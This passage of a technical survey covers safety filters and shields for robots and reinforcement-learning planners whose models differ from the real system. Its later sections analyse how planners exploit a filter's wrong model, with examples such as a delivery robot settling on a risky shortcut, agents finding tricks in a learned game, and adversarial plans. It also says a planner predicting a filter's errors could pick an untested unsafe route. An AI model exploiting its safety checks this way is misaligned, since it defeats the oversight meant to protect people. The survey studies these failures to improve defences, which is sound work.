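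The simplest repair is to add a margin, so that the filter protects a line m metres in front of the wall. The cart then starts 10 − m metres from that line and overshoots it by 4.3 per cent of that distance. To keep the cart from passing the wall, the margin must satisfy m = e^(−π)(10 − m), which gives 0.41 m. This is enough only if the cart starts at rest. With this margin, a cart that reaches the 10 m point at the full permitted speed would still end up 0.23 m past the wall. It would need a margin of 0.63 m.

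Another repair is to halve α to 0.5, so that λ = 4α. If the cart starts out approaching the wall no faster than λx/2, it then stays on the right side whatever the planner commands, because x′ + λx/2 cannot become negative. The drawback is that the filter permits only half the approach speed it did before at every distance.

The cart's equation also ignores limits on the actuators. With α = 1, the filter would let a car drive at 20 m/s when it is 20 m from a wall, but a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (Molnar and Ames, 2023) handles such limits by combining the reduced-order model with a backup policy, and adds robustness to differences between the model and the real system. In a detailed simulation, the filter steered a four-legged robot around an obstacle using a unicycle model, which treats the robot as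 a point that can only drive forwards and turn.

### How fast the tracking must be

The general theorems replace the cart's lag with an assumption about tracking, meaning how well the real system follows the filter's commands. Ames, Moeller and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms*, give a compact version. Let V be a function that bounds the tracking error, and suppose that

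V′ ≤ −λV and h′ ≥ −αh − γV.

In words, the error shrinks at rate λ, and until it has gone it can make h fall faster than the filter intended. Now combine the two functions into

H = (λ − α)h − γV.

If λ is greater than α, the two inequalities give H′ ≥ −(λ − α)αh − (λ − α)γV + λγV = −αH. So if H starts non-negative, both H and h stay non-negative. Because H must start non-negative, a system whose velocity is initially far from its command needs more room.

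The cart with λ = 2 and α = 1 crosses the wall although λ exceeds α. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the error relative to a moving command. The cart's error is e = x′ − v, and because v = −αx changes as the cart moves, e′ = −λe + αx′. The second term keeps producing new error. Adding the command's rate of change to the controller, giving x″ = −λ(x′ − v) + v′, would make the error shrink at rate λ and keep the cart safe with λ = 2. An engineer who measures how quickly a robot responds to a sudden change of command, and uses that figure as λ, may therefore wrongly conclude that the theorem applies.

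Compton, Cohen and Ames (2024), in *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, say that tracking without any lasting error "never holds in practice". They allow for lasting error by assuming only V′ ≤ −λV + μ, and compensate by requiring h′ ≥ −αh + δ for a large enough constant δ. For the pushing cart with a top speed of 10 m/s and λ = 2, their theorem requires δ = 5 m/s, equivalent to a margin of 5 m. That is the distance the cart covers in 1/λ = 0.5 seconds at top speed, and about eight times the margin the exact solution requires. The bound is loose because it covers every motion consistent with the tracking assumption, including many that this cart can't perform.

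The system can also reduce the tracking error by learning as it runs. In *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026), the filter enforces safety on a known reference model while an adaptive controller makes the uncertain real system follow that model. The filter has to allow for the mismatch between the two while the controller adapts.

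### Simulation functions

Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* that many commercial robots come with a good tracking controller that the user can't easily modify. A drone, for example, accepts velocity commands as if from a joystick, and its own software works out the motor thrusts. They therefore ask which commands are safe to send to the existing controller, rather than designing a new one.

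They link the two models by projections, which extract from the full state the variables that the simple model uses. For a quadrotor, these are its horizontal position and velocity. A simulation function V then certifies that the full system can imitate the simple one:

V ≥ ρ‖actual velocity − commanded velocity‖² and V′ ≤ −λV + ι.

Here ρ and λ are positive, and ι allows for an error that never disappears. The filter's condition on h gets an extra term, (1/ε)‖∇h‖² in the quadrotor's case, as a reserve against tracking errors. The theorem applies if

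λ ≥ α + εμ/(4ρ),

where μ sets the weight of the tracking error in the combined barrier function h − V/μ. For any given tracking controller with a simulation function, a designer can satisfy this inequality by making α and ε small enough.

If the simple model matches the projected motion exactly and ι is zero, the system never violates its limit. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees only that h stays above a slightly negative value, −(1/α)(σδ²/4 + ι/μ), where δ bounds the mismatch between the models and σ is a setting of the filter. The designer must leave a margin to cover the possible violation. Lowering α, which slows the approach to the limit, makes the first condition easier to satisfy but increases the possible violation.

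In simulation, a quadrotor had to fly around a cylinder while the filter modelled the quadrotor as a point in the plane. With the same tracking controller throughout, the quadrotor was unsafe at α = 2 and safe at α = 1 and α = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues then tried the method on ARCHER, a one-legged hopping robot that is hard to control because it can change direction only when its foot is on the ground. A person used a joystick to command the robot from place to place, ignoring the obstacles in between, and with α = 0.4 the robot avoided them all.

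If V is unknown, Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with very small values of α and ε and raising them until the robot performs well enough. This is sensible, but it covers only the manoeuvres tested, as does an error bound taken from operating data.

### Margins learned from simulation

A constant margin has to cover the worst case everywhere. Compton and colleagues make the margin δ depend on the full state, so that it is large only where the simple model is about to go wrong. They compute it as follows:

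1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Simulate the full system under the filter for a fixed time.
3. Find the moment at which the barrier condition fails by the most.
4. Raise δ in proportion to that failure, or lower it if there was room to spare.
5. Repeat until δ settles.

This is slow, so they also train a neural network to predict δ from many simulations run in parallel. The training penalises underestimates more than overestimates, because an underestimate can cause a collision. They randomise the robot's centre of mass, since the real one is uncertain and the robot is very sensitive to it.

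They also tested the method on ARCHER, a hopping robot whose full model has 16 state variables, while the barrier function uses only its position in the plane. With no margin, the robot violated the safety constraint several times as it crossed a cluttered area. With either version of the margin δ, it stayed safe throughout. The version computed during the run updated only about 5 times a second, too slow to follow a single hop. The network ran at 100 times a second, and its margin rose while the robot was in the air and unable to change its velocity, then dropped when it landed.

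The theorem behind the method applies to the exact δ, which accounts for the whole future, not to a network's estimate from simulations of limited length. The experiment also demonstrates the method on only one course. But it suggests a way to use a detailed model while keeping the barrier function simple, by using δ to account for the missing variables. The filter can then distinguish a robot in mid-hop from one on the ground, even if both have the same position.

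### Bounding unknown actuator dynamics

Learned margins need a simulator of the full system. *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Seiler, Jankovic and Hellstrom, 2021) covers the case where the engineer knows only roughly what the model leaves out, such as a delay of unknown length.

Their example is a point mass that must avoid a round obstacle. Unlike the cart's filter, this one models velocity, and its command is a force. Force directly changes only the second derivative of distance, so the filter requires h″ ≥ −α²h − 2αh′, with α = 5. The filter works until each command arrives 0.13 seconds late. The commands then oscillate and the mass cuts slightly into the obstacle, because the model still omits the delay.

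Seiler and colleagues write the force that actually arrives as u + w. For a delay τ, the discrepancy is w(t) = u(t − τ) − u(t). It is small if commands change slowly and large if they change abruptly, so any fixed limit on w would have to cover the most abrupt planner. An integral quadratic constraint limits w in relation to the commands instead:

∫₀ᵀ e^(αt)(z² − w²) dt ≥ 0 for every T.

Here z is the output of a known linear system F that receives the same commands. Under the constraint, the accumulated, weighted energy of the discrepancy never exceeds that of z. To find a suitable F, the designer plots how strongly the discrepancy responds to commands of each frequency, then chooses an F that responds at least as strongly.

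The filter then requires, for every possible w,

h′ − β(z² − w²) ≥ −αh,

with h′ calculated from u + w and β a positive constant. The proof is short. Multiplying by e^(αt) and integrating gives

h(T)e^(αT) ≥ h(0) + β∫₀ᵀ e^(αt)(z² − w²) dt ≥ h(0),

so h never becomes negative. The momentary value of w can be anything, because only the running total matters.

Applied to the cart, with x′ = v + w, the worst possible w is −1/(2β), and the condition becomes

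v ≥ −αx + 1/(4β) + βz².

The filter keeps a constant reserve of 1/(4β) and another that grows with recent command activity. The constant reserve is large when β is small, but a large β penalises activity so heavily that there may be no command that satisfies the condition, since z can depend on the present command as well as past ones. Seiler and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisation may have no solution, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

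In their simulation with the 0.13-second delay, the new filter kept the mass clear of the obstacle by steering it along a wider path, and the filter's commands oscillated less. They fitted F to ten sample delays up to 0.13 seconds. They note that a filter designed for a known delay can be less conservative, so the path is wider partly because the delay is unknown.

### When the omitted part is fast

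Engineers often justify a reduced-order model by saying that whatever it omits is fast. Motor current, for example, usually settles long before a robot arm has moved noticeably. Timescale separation, also called singular perturbation theory, makes this argument precise. Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Safe Control of Feedback-Interconnected Systems via Singular Perturbations*, apply it to safety filters. They split the system into a slow part x and a fast part z:

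x′ = f(x, z, u) and εz′ = g(z, x, u).

The smaller ε is, the faster z moves. The filter's model assumes that z is always at the equilibrium for the current x and u. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- the safety limits involve only the slow variables;
- the fast part has such an equilibrium, which varies smoothly;
- with x and u held still, z approaches its equilibrium exponentially;
- the filter satisfies a stricter condition, h′ ≥ −α(h) + η, with η above zero.

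The full system then stays safe for every ε below some threshold, provided it starts where h(x) is at least U. The function U measures how far z is from equilibrium, so a motor current far from its settled value uses up some of the safety margin. The proof also needs the reserve η to absorb the errors that arise while z catches up.

The proof gives an explicit threshold, which can be very strict. For the cart on its last 10 m, ε is 1/λ. With α = 1 and η = 0.1 m/s, the proof's inequalities hold only if λ is above about 100, although 4 is enough in the exact solution. A reserve of 1 m/s lowers the required λ to about 11. Failing to meet the threshold is therefore weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

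Di Gregorio and colleagues simulated a two-joint arm among five obstacles, with a filter that ignored how motor current builds up. They tested ten motor inductances between 0.001 and 0.035. The arm was safe at low inductances, where the current responds quickly, but broke its limits above a critical value.

Their other simulation treated the filter's computation as the fast part. A point had to stay between 0 and 10 while the planner pushed it towards 0, and an algorithm gradually improved the filter's answer as the point moved. An exact filter kept the point safe, but the gradual one did so only if the algorithm ran fast enough. A filter with a perfect model of the machine can therefore still fail because it doesn't account for its own computing time.

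*Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) gives a fuller version of the theory. It proves that the certified region grows as the fast part becomes faster, and matches the reduced-order model's own region in the limit. This supports the engineers' usual argument, but only for omitted parts that settle on their own. The argument would apply much less well to a lightly damped flexible link that keeps vibrating.

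### FaSTrack: a crude planner and a detailed tracker

Designers can also reverse the arrangement and give the crude model to the planner. In *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021), the planner uses a model simple enough for real-time replanning, and a tracking controller based on a detailed model follows the plan. Before the robot moves, the method calculates the greatest distance the robot can stray from the plan. The planner then treats every obstacle as larger by that distance, which is in effect the radius of a tube around the plan.

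The calculation is a pursuit game. The planner's point tries to escape, helped by the worst possible wind, and the tracker tries to stay close. The game's value for a given starting position is

V(r) = the largest error over time, when the pursuer minimises it and the evader and wind maximise it.

Here r is the state of the tracker relative to the plan. If both sides play optimally from r, the error never exceeds V(r). If the planner or the wind plays less than optimally, the tracker's task only gets easier. The set of relative states where V is lowest gives the smallest error bound the tracker can guarantee.

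The case of motion along a straight line can be solved by hand. The planner's point can move at up to 2 m/s in either direction and reverse instantly, while the tracker can accelerate at up to 4 m/s². Suppose both are at the same position, moving at 2 m/s, when the point reverses. The tracker needs one second to match the point's new velocity, and a 2 m gap opens in that time.

The tracker does better by following 1 m behind. When the point reverses, the same 2 m swing takes the tracker from 1 m on one side to 1 m on the other. The worst-case error is therefore 1 m. In general, it is the square of the planner's top speed divided by the tracker's acceleration, so halving the top speed would reduce it to 0.25 m.

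Realistic systems need numerical solutions. In Chen and colleagues' first example, a car with five state variables followed a planner that ignored changes in speed and turning rate. The bound on tracking error was 0.065 units of distance and took about 23 hours to compute. With random disturbances, the error stayed below 0.05 while the tracker used the optimal controller. In another example, a quadrotor with ten state variables followed a planner that treated it as a point with a freely chosen velocity. The bound was 0.9 m, and the error stayed below it even when the simulated wind blew in the worst direction at every moment.

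*Robust Tracking with Model Mismatch for Fast and Safe Planning* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2018) puts the practical limit for solving the game exactly at about five state variables, unless the system has a special form. The quadrotor could be solved exactly because its equations split into smaller independent groups. Instead of solving the game, Singh and colleagues search for a polynomial that proves the tracker can always push the error back inwards from the edge of some region. The resulting bound may be larger than the game's, but they could apply the method to a system with eight state variables, which was too large for the exact calculation.

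For some pairs of models, the tracker can't keep up with the planner indefinitely, so the bound grows with time and the guarantee is useful only for a limited period. The designer can usually fix this by making the planning model slower or less agile.

With FaSTrack, errors in the planner's crude model make plans less efficient but not unsafe, because the bound already includes the planner's worst behaviour. Safety depends on the detailed model and its disturbance limits. If the tracker's model also leaves out an actuator lag, the game assumes a pursuer that reacts faster than the real robot. In the straight-line example, a quarter-second response delay lets the gap grow by up to another metre before the tracker begins to brake.

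## Theory: when a planner can profit from a wrong model

Tubes and tracking margins limit the damage a model error can do, but they don't establish whether planners tend to find the errors. With a good enough filter this doesn't matter, because the system stays safe whatever the planner proposes. That guarantee has been proved, and it is the strongest argument for filters.

### What a perfect filter guarantees

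In reinforcement learning, a planner tries actions, receives rewards and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not reduce such a planner's long-run performance, although many researchers have assumed that safety filters do.

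Their definition starts from the largest possible safe set. An action is safe in state s if every state that could follow it lies in that set, and A(s) is the set of all such actions. A filter φ turns a proposed action a into the action that the system carries out. It is perfect if, in every state of the safe set,

- φ(s, a) is in A(s) for every proposal a;
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A(s).

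The first condition rules out false acceptances and the second rules out false refusals. The theorem also assumes that training starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the filter nor the environment changes over time. It then has three parts:

- The system stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the planner proposes.
- A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges with the filter in place.
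- A planner that earns the most possible with the filter in place earns as much as the best policy that never fails.

The third part holds because a perfect filter can output every safe action and nothing else. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same problem as choosing the best safe action.

Oh and colleagues tested this on a simulated wheeled robot with two tasks. One filter used model predictive shielding, with a standstill as the resting state. It allowed no violations in any of the five training runs per task. The benchmark supplies no equations of motion, so this filter had to predict with the simulator itself, which left no model gap. Another filter used a neural network to estimate which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than two standard training methods did without a filter. With either filter, the planner earned at least as much reward as with those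 methods.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to two-player games. In one such game, four-legged robots race to each other's end of a field and lose if they fall, leave the field or cause a collision. If both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing strategy, then neither could gain in the unfiltered game by switching to another safe strategy. The theorem doesn't cover an opponent who is willing to play unsafely.

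### What changes when the filter's model is wrong

Oh and colleagues define safe actions by what the real system might do. A filter with a crude model can still be perfect if the model's errors never make it classify a safe action as unsafe or an unsafe action as safe. Otherwise, the filter fails at least one of the two conditions.

The theorem's convergence proof requires only that the filter stay the same over time, not that it be correct. Training can therefore still converge with a wrong filter, but to the best policy that filter permits. The rewards might include no penalty for accidents, because a perfect filter would prevent them all.

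Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per delivery, and each delivery counts 1 per cent less than the one before. The usual route is then worth 100 points. A shortcut across a polished floor raises the earnings to 1.2 points per delivery, but after each delivery there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the robot falls and earns nothing more. The filter's model assumes that all floors have the same grip, so the filter allows the shortcut. The shortcut is worth 1.2/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 109 points, so training will favour it. It would remain worth more than the usual route at any risk below about 0.2 per cent per delivery. Even at 0.1 per cent, the robot has a 63 per cent chance of falling within a thousand deliveries.

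A penalty of slightly more than 100 points for each fall would make the shortcut unattractive. But the designer would then be relying on the planner for safety, which was supposed to be the filter's job.

The experiment with the wheeled robot offers some evidence against this worry. Oh and colleagues observe that the violation counts levelled off during training, so the planners were evidently not learning to violate the limits more often. In those tasks, however, a violation ended the episode and the planner lost its remaining rewards, so it may have had little to gain from the filter's mistakes.

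Oh and colleagues advise designers to train and deploy with the most permissive filter available. This is good advice for choosing among filters that prevent every failure, but when there is a model gap, a filter may be permissive because it is wrong about which actions are safe.

### Shields and abstractions

Computer scientists had already developed a similar guarantee for filters that use a finite model. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call such a filter a shield and compute it by solving a game. In this game, the shield chooses actions, and the environment responds with anything the model allows. The shield wins if no failure ever occurs, and it permits exactly the actions after which it can still win.

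The shield's model is an abstraction, a finite description that keeps only what matters for safety. In one example, a planner learns to run a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open and flows out at up to 1 litre per second. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The abstraction leaves out the heater's energy use, which the planner is trying to reduce. The shield blocks the planner from opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100.

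This model is much cruder than the real tank, but the guarantee is complete because the model allows for everything the tank can do. It also allows for things that may not happen, so the shield can block safe actions. For example, if water is flowing out at 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 95 litres would bring the level to at most 98, but the shield blocks it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable with this model, because for every action the shield blocks, some system that fits the model and the history so far might fail.

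The guarantee can fail if the abstraction is wrong. For example, if the pipe can deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres brings the level to 102. The correctness proof shows only that a failure cannot happen before something contradicts the abstraction. In the game, any contradiction counts as a win for the shield, and the play moves to a "paradise state" from which the shield always wins. Taken literally, this means that the shield permits every action once an observation contradicts its model. A designer could instead use the contradiction to trigger an alarm and shut the valve.

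Shields also have a limit that applies even when the model is correct. Some systems can't avoid all risk, so designers set a maximum probability of failure. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can then always be both safe and fully permissive. In their example, the permitted risk is 50 per cent, and chance sends the system to one of two states. Each state offers a harmless action and one that certainly leads to failure.

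A policy that takes the fatal action only in the left-hand state is within the limit, and so is one that takes it only in the right-hand state, so a fully permissive shield must allow both. But the shield observes only the state that comes up, so it would also allow a policy that takes the fatal action in both states, and that policy always fails. The perfect filter of Oh and colleagues avoids this problem because it tolerates no risk.

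### A set of models instead of one

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the shield's single model with a set of models. For each state and action, the set gives a range of probabilities for every possible next state. The shield's risk calculation uses the worst probabilities these ranges allow. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, any planner that obeys the shield keeps the real system's risk of failure below the chosen limit.

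Their shield also requires more from the planner than Heck and colleagues' does. At each step, the planner must specify in advance how it divides the remaining risk among the possible next states. In the example with two states, it would have to assign the whole allowance to one state before the outcome is known. The shield can then take into account what the planner would have done in the other state, which lets it be both safe and nearly as permissive as possible.

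Hamel-De le Court and colleagues find the ranges by sampling every action in every state many times in a simulator and calculating confidence intervals. This avoids the gaps in ordinary operating data, but it requires a simulator that reproduces the real probabilities and a model small enough to sample completely.

The experiments compared shields on three simulated problems, including the game Pacman. Shields built from a single best estimate of the probabilities often missed the safety target when there were few or moderately many samples, although the planners earned high rewards. The robust shields met the target throughout. They were cautious with few samples and became more permissive with more. On a slippery version of Pacman, the ranges from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the target. The safety rates come from only 15 test episodes per run, averaged over three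 runs, so the proof is better evidence of the robust shields' safety than the measurements are.

Sampling can't rule out an event just because it has never occurred. If a thousand trials of an action never lead to some state, a 95 per cent interval of the kind used here still allows a probability of up to 0.37 per cent. If the true probability were that high, a planner that repeated the action another thousand times would almost certainly reach the state at least once. To decide that an unseen transition doesn't exist, engineers have to know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for every real transition. Sampling also fails if the model leaves out a state variable that matters, because there is then no single probability to estimate.

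### Why two models disagree about some pair of policies

A robust shield protects against every model in its set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines what can happen when a planner optimises against a single, incorrect model. It defines model exploitation by how two models rank policies.

Let J(π) be the total reward that a model predicts for policy π, with later rewards discounted. Two models, with predictions J₁ and J₂, are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

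J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π′) > J₂(π).

Changing from π′ to π then increases reward under one model and decreases it under the other. If one of the models is the real system, a planner that uses the other can reduce its actual reward while its predicted reward rises.

The main theorem is that such a pair of policies almost always exists. It requires that neither model predicts the same reward for every policy, that the two models don't rank all policies identically, and that the planner can adjust its policy slightly in any direction.

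For example, suppose a policy has just two adjustable probabilities, p and q. Near one setting of these, J₁ rises by 2 points per unit of p and 1 point per unit of q, while J₂ rises by 1 point per unit of p and 2 per unit of q. Raising p by 0.1 and lowering q by 0.1 then increases J₁ by 0.1 and decreases J₂ by 0.1, so the policies before and after this step form an exploiting pair.

A step like this exists whenever the two models' directions of steepest improvement differ, even slightly. If the directions agreed at every policy in some region, they would agree at all policies, because J is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's probabilities. The two models would then rank all policies identically, which the theorem excludes.

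The theorem affects good policies as well as bad ones, because it also applies to the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best one, however small the distance. It may not apply to a planner that chooses from a short fixed list. The paper gives an example with three policies in which, under every possible model, one earns all the reward, one earns none and one falls in between, so every model ranks them in the same order.

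### The safe horizon

Many of these reversals may be too small to matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also asks when the two models can disagree by more than ε in both directions. The answer depends on how far ahead the planner looks. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, the effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event one step ahead. No reversal larger than ε is possible if h is at most

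H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, H = (1.5 + √(0.25 + 200))/2, or about 7.8 steps. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep h below √(ε/δ), which is about 7.1 steps here.

The proof starts from a known limit on how much the two models can disagree about a single policy:

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

A reversal larger than ε can occur only if the disagreements about the two policies add up to more than 2ε, so B must exceed ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the formula.

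The bound B cannot be improved in general, because a two-state system reaches it. One state gives 1 point per step, and the other gives nothing and has no exit. In the first state, one action is harmless and the other leads to the dead end with probability δ, but the two models disagree about which is which. Under each model, the policy that always takes the action the model treats as harmless scores h, and the other policy scores h/(1 + (h − 1)δ). The models therefore rank the two policies in opposite order by exactly B.

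| Effective horizon h (with δ = 0.01) | Largest possible reversal | Share of the maximum reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.8 steps | 0.5 | 6% |
| 20 steps | 3.2 | 16% |
| 100 steps | 49.7 | 50% |

For a car that makes 20 decisions per second, 7.8 steps is about 0.4 seconds. Stopping from 20 m/s on the wet road takes five seconds, or 100 steps. Reversals would stay below 0.5 over those 100 steps only if the models' one-step predictions differed by no more than about 0.005 per cent.

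These figures are worst cases, and δ can be large even when two models of a machine differ only slightly. If one model predicts that the car will be at exactly 10.000 m and the other predicts 10.001 m, they agree on no outcome, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε steps. In a tube, the same error would count as only a millimetre. The theorems also assume a finite number of states and actions, so applying them to a car requires first dividing its positions and speeds into cells.

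### Applying the result to a filter

The paper's theorems about planning for reward hold for any reward, including one for safety. If each step outside the failure set earns 1 point and every step after a failure earns nothing, J(π) measures how long the system is likely to survive under π. Unless the filter's model and the real system rank all policies identically by this measure, some policy scores as safer than another under the filter's model but is more dangerous in the real system. This conclusion is an inference from the theorem and doesn't appear in the paper.

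Such a reversal doesn't mean that the filter will pass a dangerous action, because a filter compares each action with a threshold rather than ranking policies against each other. If both policies are comfortably safe, the filter can pass either one without harm, whichever it rates higher. A filter can also fail without any reversal. On the wet road, as in the filter's dry-road model, braking earlier leaves more room. The filter still passes a fatal action because its model overestimates how much room is left.

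The limit B is more useful for a filter than the ranking theorem because it applies to each policy separately. If the filter passes a policy only when its predicted survival exceeds the threshold by at least B, the policy's true survival can't fall below the threshold. This is a form of constraint tightening, with the same drawback and the same need for a valid error bound. With δ = 0.01, B is 3.2 steps at an effective horizon of 20 steps and half the maximum score at 100 steps.

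The theorem proves that a bad pair exists, but not how common such pairs are, how large the reversals will be, or whether a planner will find one. A planner that optimises deliveries may arrive at a policy whose safety the filter misestimates if risky behaviour increases deliveries, even though it isn't searching for such policies. Experiments have to determine how often this happens, and simulations have measured it in some settings.

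### What the planner knows about the filter

Suppose the delivery robot has ten equally fast shortcuts, each with the same small risk of a fall. The filter rejects nine of them and wrongly allows the one across the polished floor.

A planner that ignores the filter plans as though the robot will carry out every proposal. If it picks a shortcut at random, it picks the polished floor one time in ten. The rest of the time the filter rejects its choice, and the planner may propose it again. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which planners of this kind kept triggering the filter and made the system oscillate. Their theorem guarantees that such a planner is safe if the filter is perfect, but not that it performs well. Shielding offers the same protection if the abstraction is correct. When the filter's model is wrong, this planner runs into the errors only as often as its task happens to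 lead to them. Tests with the same planner on the same task can therefore give a fair estimate of the risk.

A planner trained through the filter tries all ten shortcuts, finds that nine never work, and settles on the polished floor. It doesn't need an explicit model of the filter to do this. Wu and colleagues say the same of their robots' policies, which also adapted to the filter. The performance theorems cover this planner only if the filter is perfect.

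Filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one may add to the problem, because many different unsafe proposals then lead to the same result. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. The planner earns the same reward for a slightly unsafe proposal as for a wildly unsafe one, so training does little to distinguish them. An action that the filter wrongly passes does change the outcome, and training can reinforce it. A common remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty proportional to the size of each correction. This would discourage the nine shortcuts the filter refuses but not the tenth, which it never corrects.

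Alshiekh and colleagues add that a planner trained behind a shield may keep proposing unsafe actions after training, because training never exposes it to their consequences. The shield therefore has to stay in place. If conditions change and the shield's model becomes wrong, the shield may start to let some of those actions through.

To predict where the filter errs, a planner needs a better model of the world than the filter's, as well as information about how the filter decides. Markgraf and colleagues compare two kinds of planner. One is simply trained with the filter in place, and the other also has the filter's formula built in, so that training can calculate how each correction depends on the proposal. Under mild assumptions, the best achievable reward is the same for both. Their proof covers filters that define safe actions correctly, but the same reasoning should apply to a wrong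 filter, because both kinds of planner can make the robot carry out the same actions.

A planner's ability to predict the filter's errors mainly affects when engineers discover them. The trained planner has to cross the polished floor many times to learn that the shortcut is worth taking. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, it falls about once in a thousand crossings, so engineers have some chance of noticing during training. A planner that predicts the filter's error can choose the polished floor on its first day in use, with no earlier falls on record. Engineers who know less about the world than the planner does may not think to test that route. The same problem arises with software agents.

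A tube or a robust shield with a valid error bound still protects against this planner, because those guarantees don't depend on what information the planner has. But if the bound fails in even one rare situation, a planner that can predict the error could choose actions that lead to that situation, while a planner that ignores the filter might never encounter it.

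## Simulations of planners that search against a wrong model

By the theorem on model exploitation, a wrong model almost always misranks some pair of policies, and a planner that searches through many options is more likely to encounter such a pair. Suppose 300 candidate plans are equally good, and a model's estimate of each plan's cost has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the plan with the lowest predicted cost will look about 2.9 points better than it is, because the planner picks the plan whose cost the model underestimates most. With 9,000 candidates, it will look about 3.8 points better. These figures assume independent errors, which real models don't have, so researchers have to measure the effect.

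### A shooting game and a ball in a cup

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a video game. In the real game, monsters shoot fireballs across a room, and the agent scores a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. One network compressed each image into 64 numbers, called a latent. A second network learned from 10,000 games of random play to predict the next latent and whether the agent would die. The agent then practised in this predicted game.

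In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from ever shooting. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent could also read the predicting network's internal memory, which has no equivalent for a player of the real game, and Ha and Schmidhuber think this access made the tricks easier to find.

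Adding randomness to the model's predictions made it harder to exploit. With very little randomness, agents averaged 2,086 points in the model's copy of the game but 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 that random play earns. At a higher setting, they averaged 918 in the copy and 1,092 in the real game. With still more randomness, the copy became too hard to learn from and the real score fell to 753. At the lowest setting, the monsters in the copy never fired whatever the agent did. The agent therefore didn't have to search for an error, so the gap between its two scores isn't a clean measure of exploitation.

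In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues separated the effect of search more clearly. They trained networks to predict the motion of five simulated machines, then compared planning with these networks to planning with the simulator. One task was to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The planner using a learned model sometimes tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model predicted collisions between the ball and cup correctly for recorded actions, and got them wrong only for actions that the planner's search found.

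A test on recorded data would therefore have missed this error. Lutter and colleagues also found that a model's average prediction error was a poor predictor of how well a planner would perform with it. Averaging the predicted reward over several networks doubled the actual reward in the cup task, presumably because the networks are less likely to all overestimate the reward of the same plan.

Planners often overestimated their future reward when they used learned models, but rarely when they used the simulator. For a simulated humanoid, the planner found actions that the model predicted would leave the body floating in mid-air, and no learned model was good enough to plan with. For the four simpler machines, planning with the best learned models earned only slightly less reward than planning with the simulator.

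### Executing the plan after every round of search

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, used world models released by other researchers to measure how often a longer search turns a working plan into a failing one. In two of the tasks, Wall and TwoRoom, an agent has to go through a door to reach a point in another room. In a third, Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube. The planner receives an image of the goal and searches for a plan that minimizes the distance between the latent the model predicts for the end of the plan and the latent of the goal image.

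The main planner uses a common search procedure called the cross-entropy method:

1. Sample 300 sequences of 25 actions.
2. Predict where each sequence leads, and keep the 30 with the lowest cost.
3. Centre the next round's samples on those 30.
4. Repeat for 30 rounds, and return the average sequence as the plan.

After every round, Tian and colleagues executed the average sequence in the simulator from the same starting point. On Wall, the plans' success rate rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30. When they extended the search to 60 rounds, the success rate fell to 28 per cent. The predicted cost kept falling during this decline.

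They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it doesn't. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems that the final plan fails, out of those that the plan from at least one round solved. It is not a share of all problems, as the counts show:

| Task | Problems | Solved after some round | Of these, failed by the final plan | Adversarial rate | Lost problems as a share of all |
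| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall | 148 | 122 | 64 | 52% | 43% |
| Cube | 200 | 152 | 25 | 16% | 12.5% |
| TwoRoom | 200 | 165 | 12 | 7% | 6% |

A problem counts as solved if any of the 30 plans reached the goal, even by luck, so some of the losses could occur without exploitation. Luck explains little of the loss on Wall, because the same planner's adversarial rate was only 5 per cent after Tian and colleagues corrected the model. The 7 per cent rate on TwoRoom is close to that, so it is weak evidence of exploitation. In all these tasks, failure means missing the goal rather than having an accident.

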